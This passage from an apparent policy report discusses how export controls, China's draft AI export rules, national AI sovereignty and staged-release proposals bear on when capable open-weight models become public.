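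Compulsory testing also has to apply wherever the developer works. Amodei admits that it would need to be global, including in China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls can restrict access to a model while its developer keeps the weights private. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June after a letter from the US Commerce Department, because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The letter moved a model that anyone could pay for back into the restricted tier. It would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had already published the weights.

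Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a chokepoint because a country can stop them at a border or a factory. Unpublished weights and hosted services are too, because one company controls them. A file on thousands of private computers is not, and American officials have no direct authority over a developer in Beijing that decides to publish.

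Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A decision by the Chinese government could therefore lengthen the buffer more than any American rule about releases. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own rather than leave their development to China.

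### Beijing has not decided

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted. He infers that, as of August, it did not consider the existing releases an unacceptable risk. Open models win Chinese companies attention, investment and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control. Webster reads this as a tension the government had not yet resolved.

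He doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the authorities already monitor the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyber threats to China's own interests might change it. Two months later, the government proposed controls that fit this prediction fairly well.

The draft of 16 October would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) explains that companies could not export the 14 "prohibited" technologies and would need a licence for the 26 "restricted" ones. GLM-5.3 can generate malicious code and find software vulnerabilities. Technology for the first would be prohibited and technology for the second restricted, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

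But the draft wouldn't apply to technology that is already public, such as GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Z.ai could therefore sell a powerful successor to foreign customers as a hosted service, but might need permission to give them the weights. That would be a tier boundary much like Anthropic's. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

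China's draft export controls cover "top-ranked" foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A boundary based on rank would move automatically, because each model would leave the restricted tier once enough others overtook it, even if no one had prepared for what it could do.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a demonstration of power, in which Beijing still allows open models to be released but makes clear that it can stop them. On that reading, the six-month lag in the example above is partly a political choice. Defenders could gain time if China tightened its policy, but they would be unwise to plan on it.

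### Countries with no say

If Washington and Beijing control when strong models become public, every other country depends on their decisions. This is the sovereignty objection to restriction, and the October draft made it more urgent. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, discusses the implications for AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it uses. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes AI sovereignty as a once-niche concern that many governments now share.

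The June shutdown is the best argument for their concern. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access because of a dispute it had no part in. If the hospital had run an open model on its own machines, no government could have switched it off. But this also makes a dangerous release irreversible, so a country can't have secure, permanent access to an open model without criminals having it too.

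Open weights also give less independence than they seem to, because a country that can keep a downloaded model forever will probably still want a better one within a year. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the supplier profits from the dependence that follows. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one European dependency with another.

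For these countries, a fixed delay has an advantage over the defence standard, because they could plan around a promise to publish after twelve months and see at once if somebody broke it. A promise to publish when defences are good enough lets the government that holds the model decide when that is, and that government might consider only the defences of its own hospitals.

### Releasing a model in stages

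*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes several levels of openness instead of a choice between secrecy and a free download. A model could become more open as evidence of its safety improves. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank lets approved scientists use its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

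A sandbox is safer than letting researchers download the model, because every approved download creates another copy that somebody can leak, as happened with Meta's Llama. A university that studies how to defend hospitals may not need its own copy. But researchers who want to change the model's internal workings would probably need more access than a simple sandbox allows.

The proposal would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests, with help from security agencies and specialists in fields such as biology. This would take some of the decision away from developers, who have a financial interest in it. But the institutes have different priorities, and a model that one country approves for publication becomes available in every country. The proposal therefore calls for common standards, and suggests starting with interim ones because formal international standards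 take too long.

It also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them. Better ways to trace a model or to stop people from removing its safeguards might eventually make release possible. People can still get around the current methods, so a developer that published such a model today would be relying on society's defences alone.
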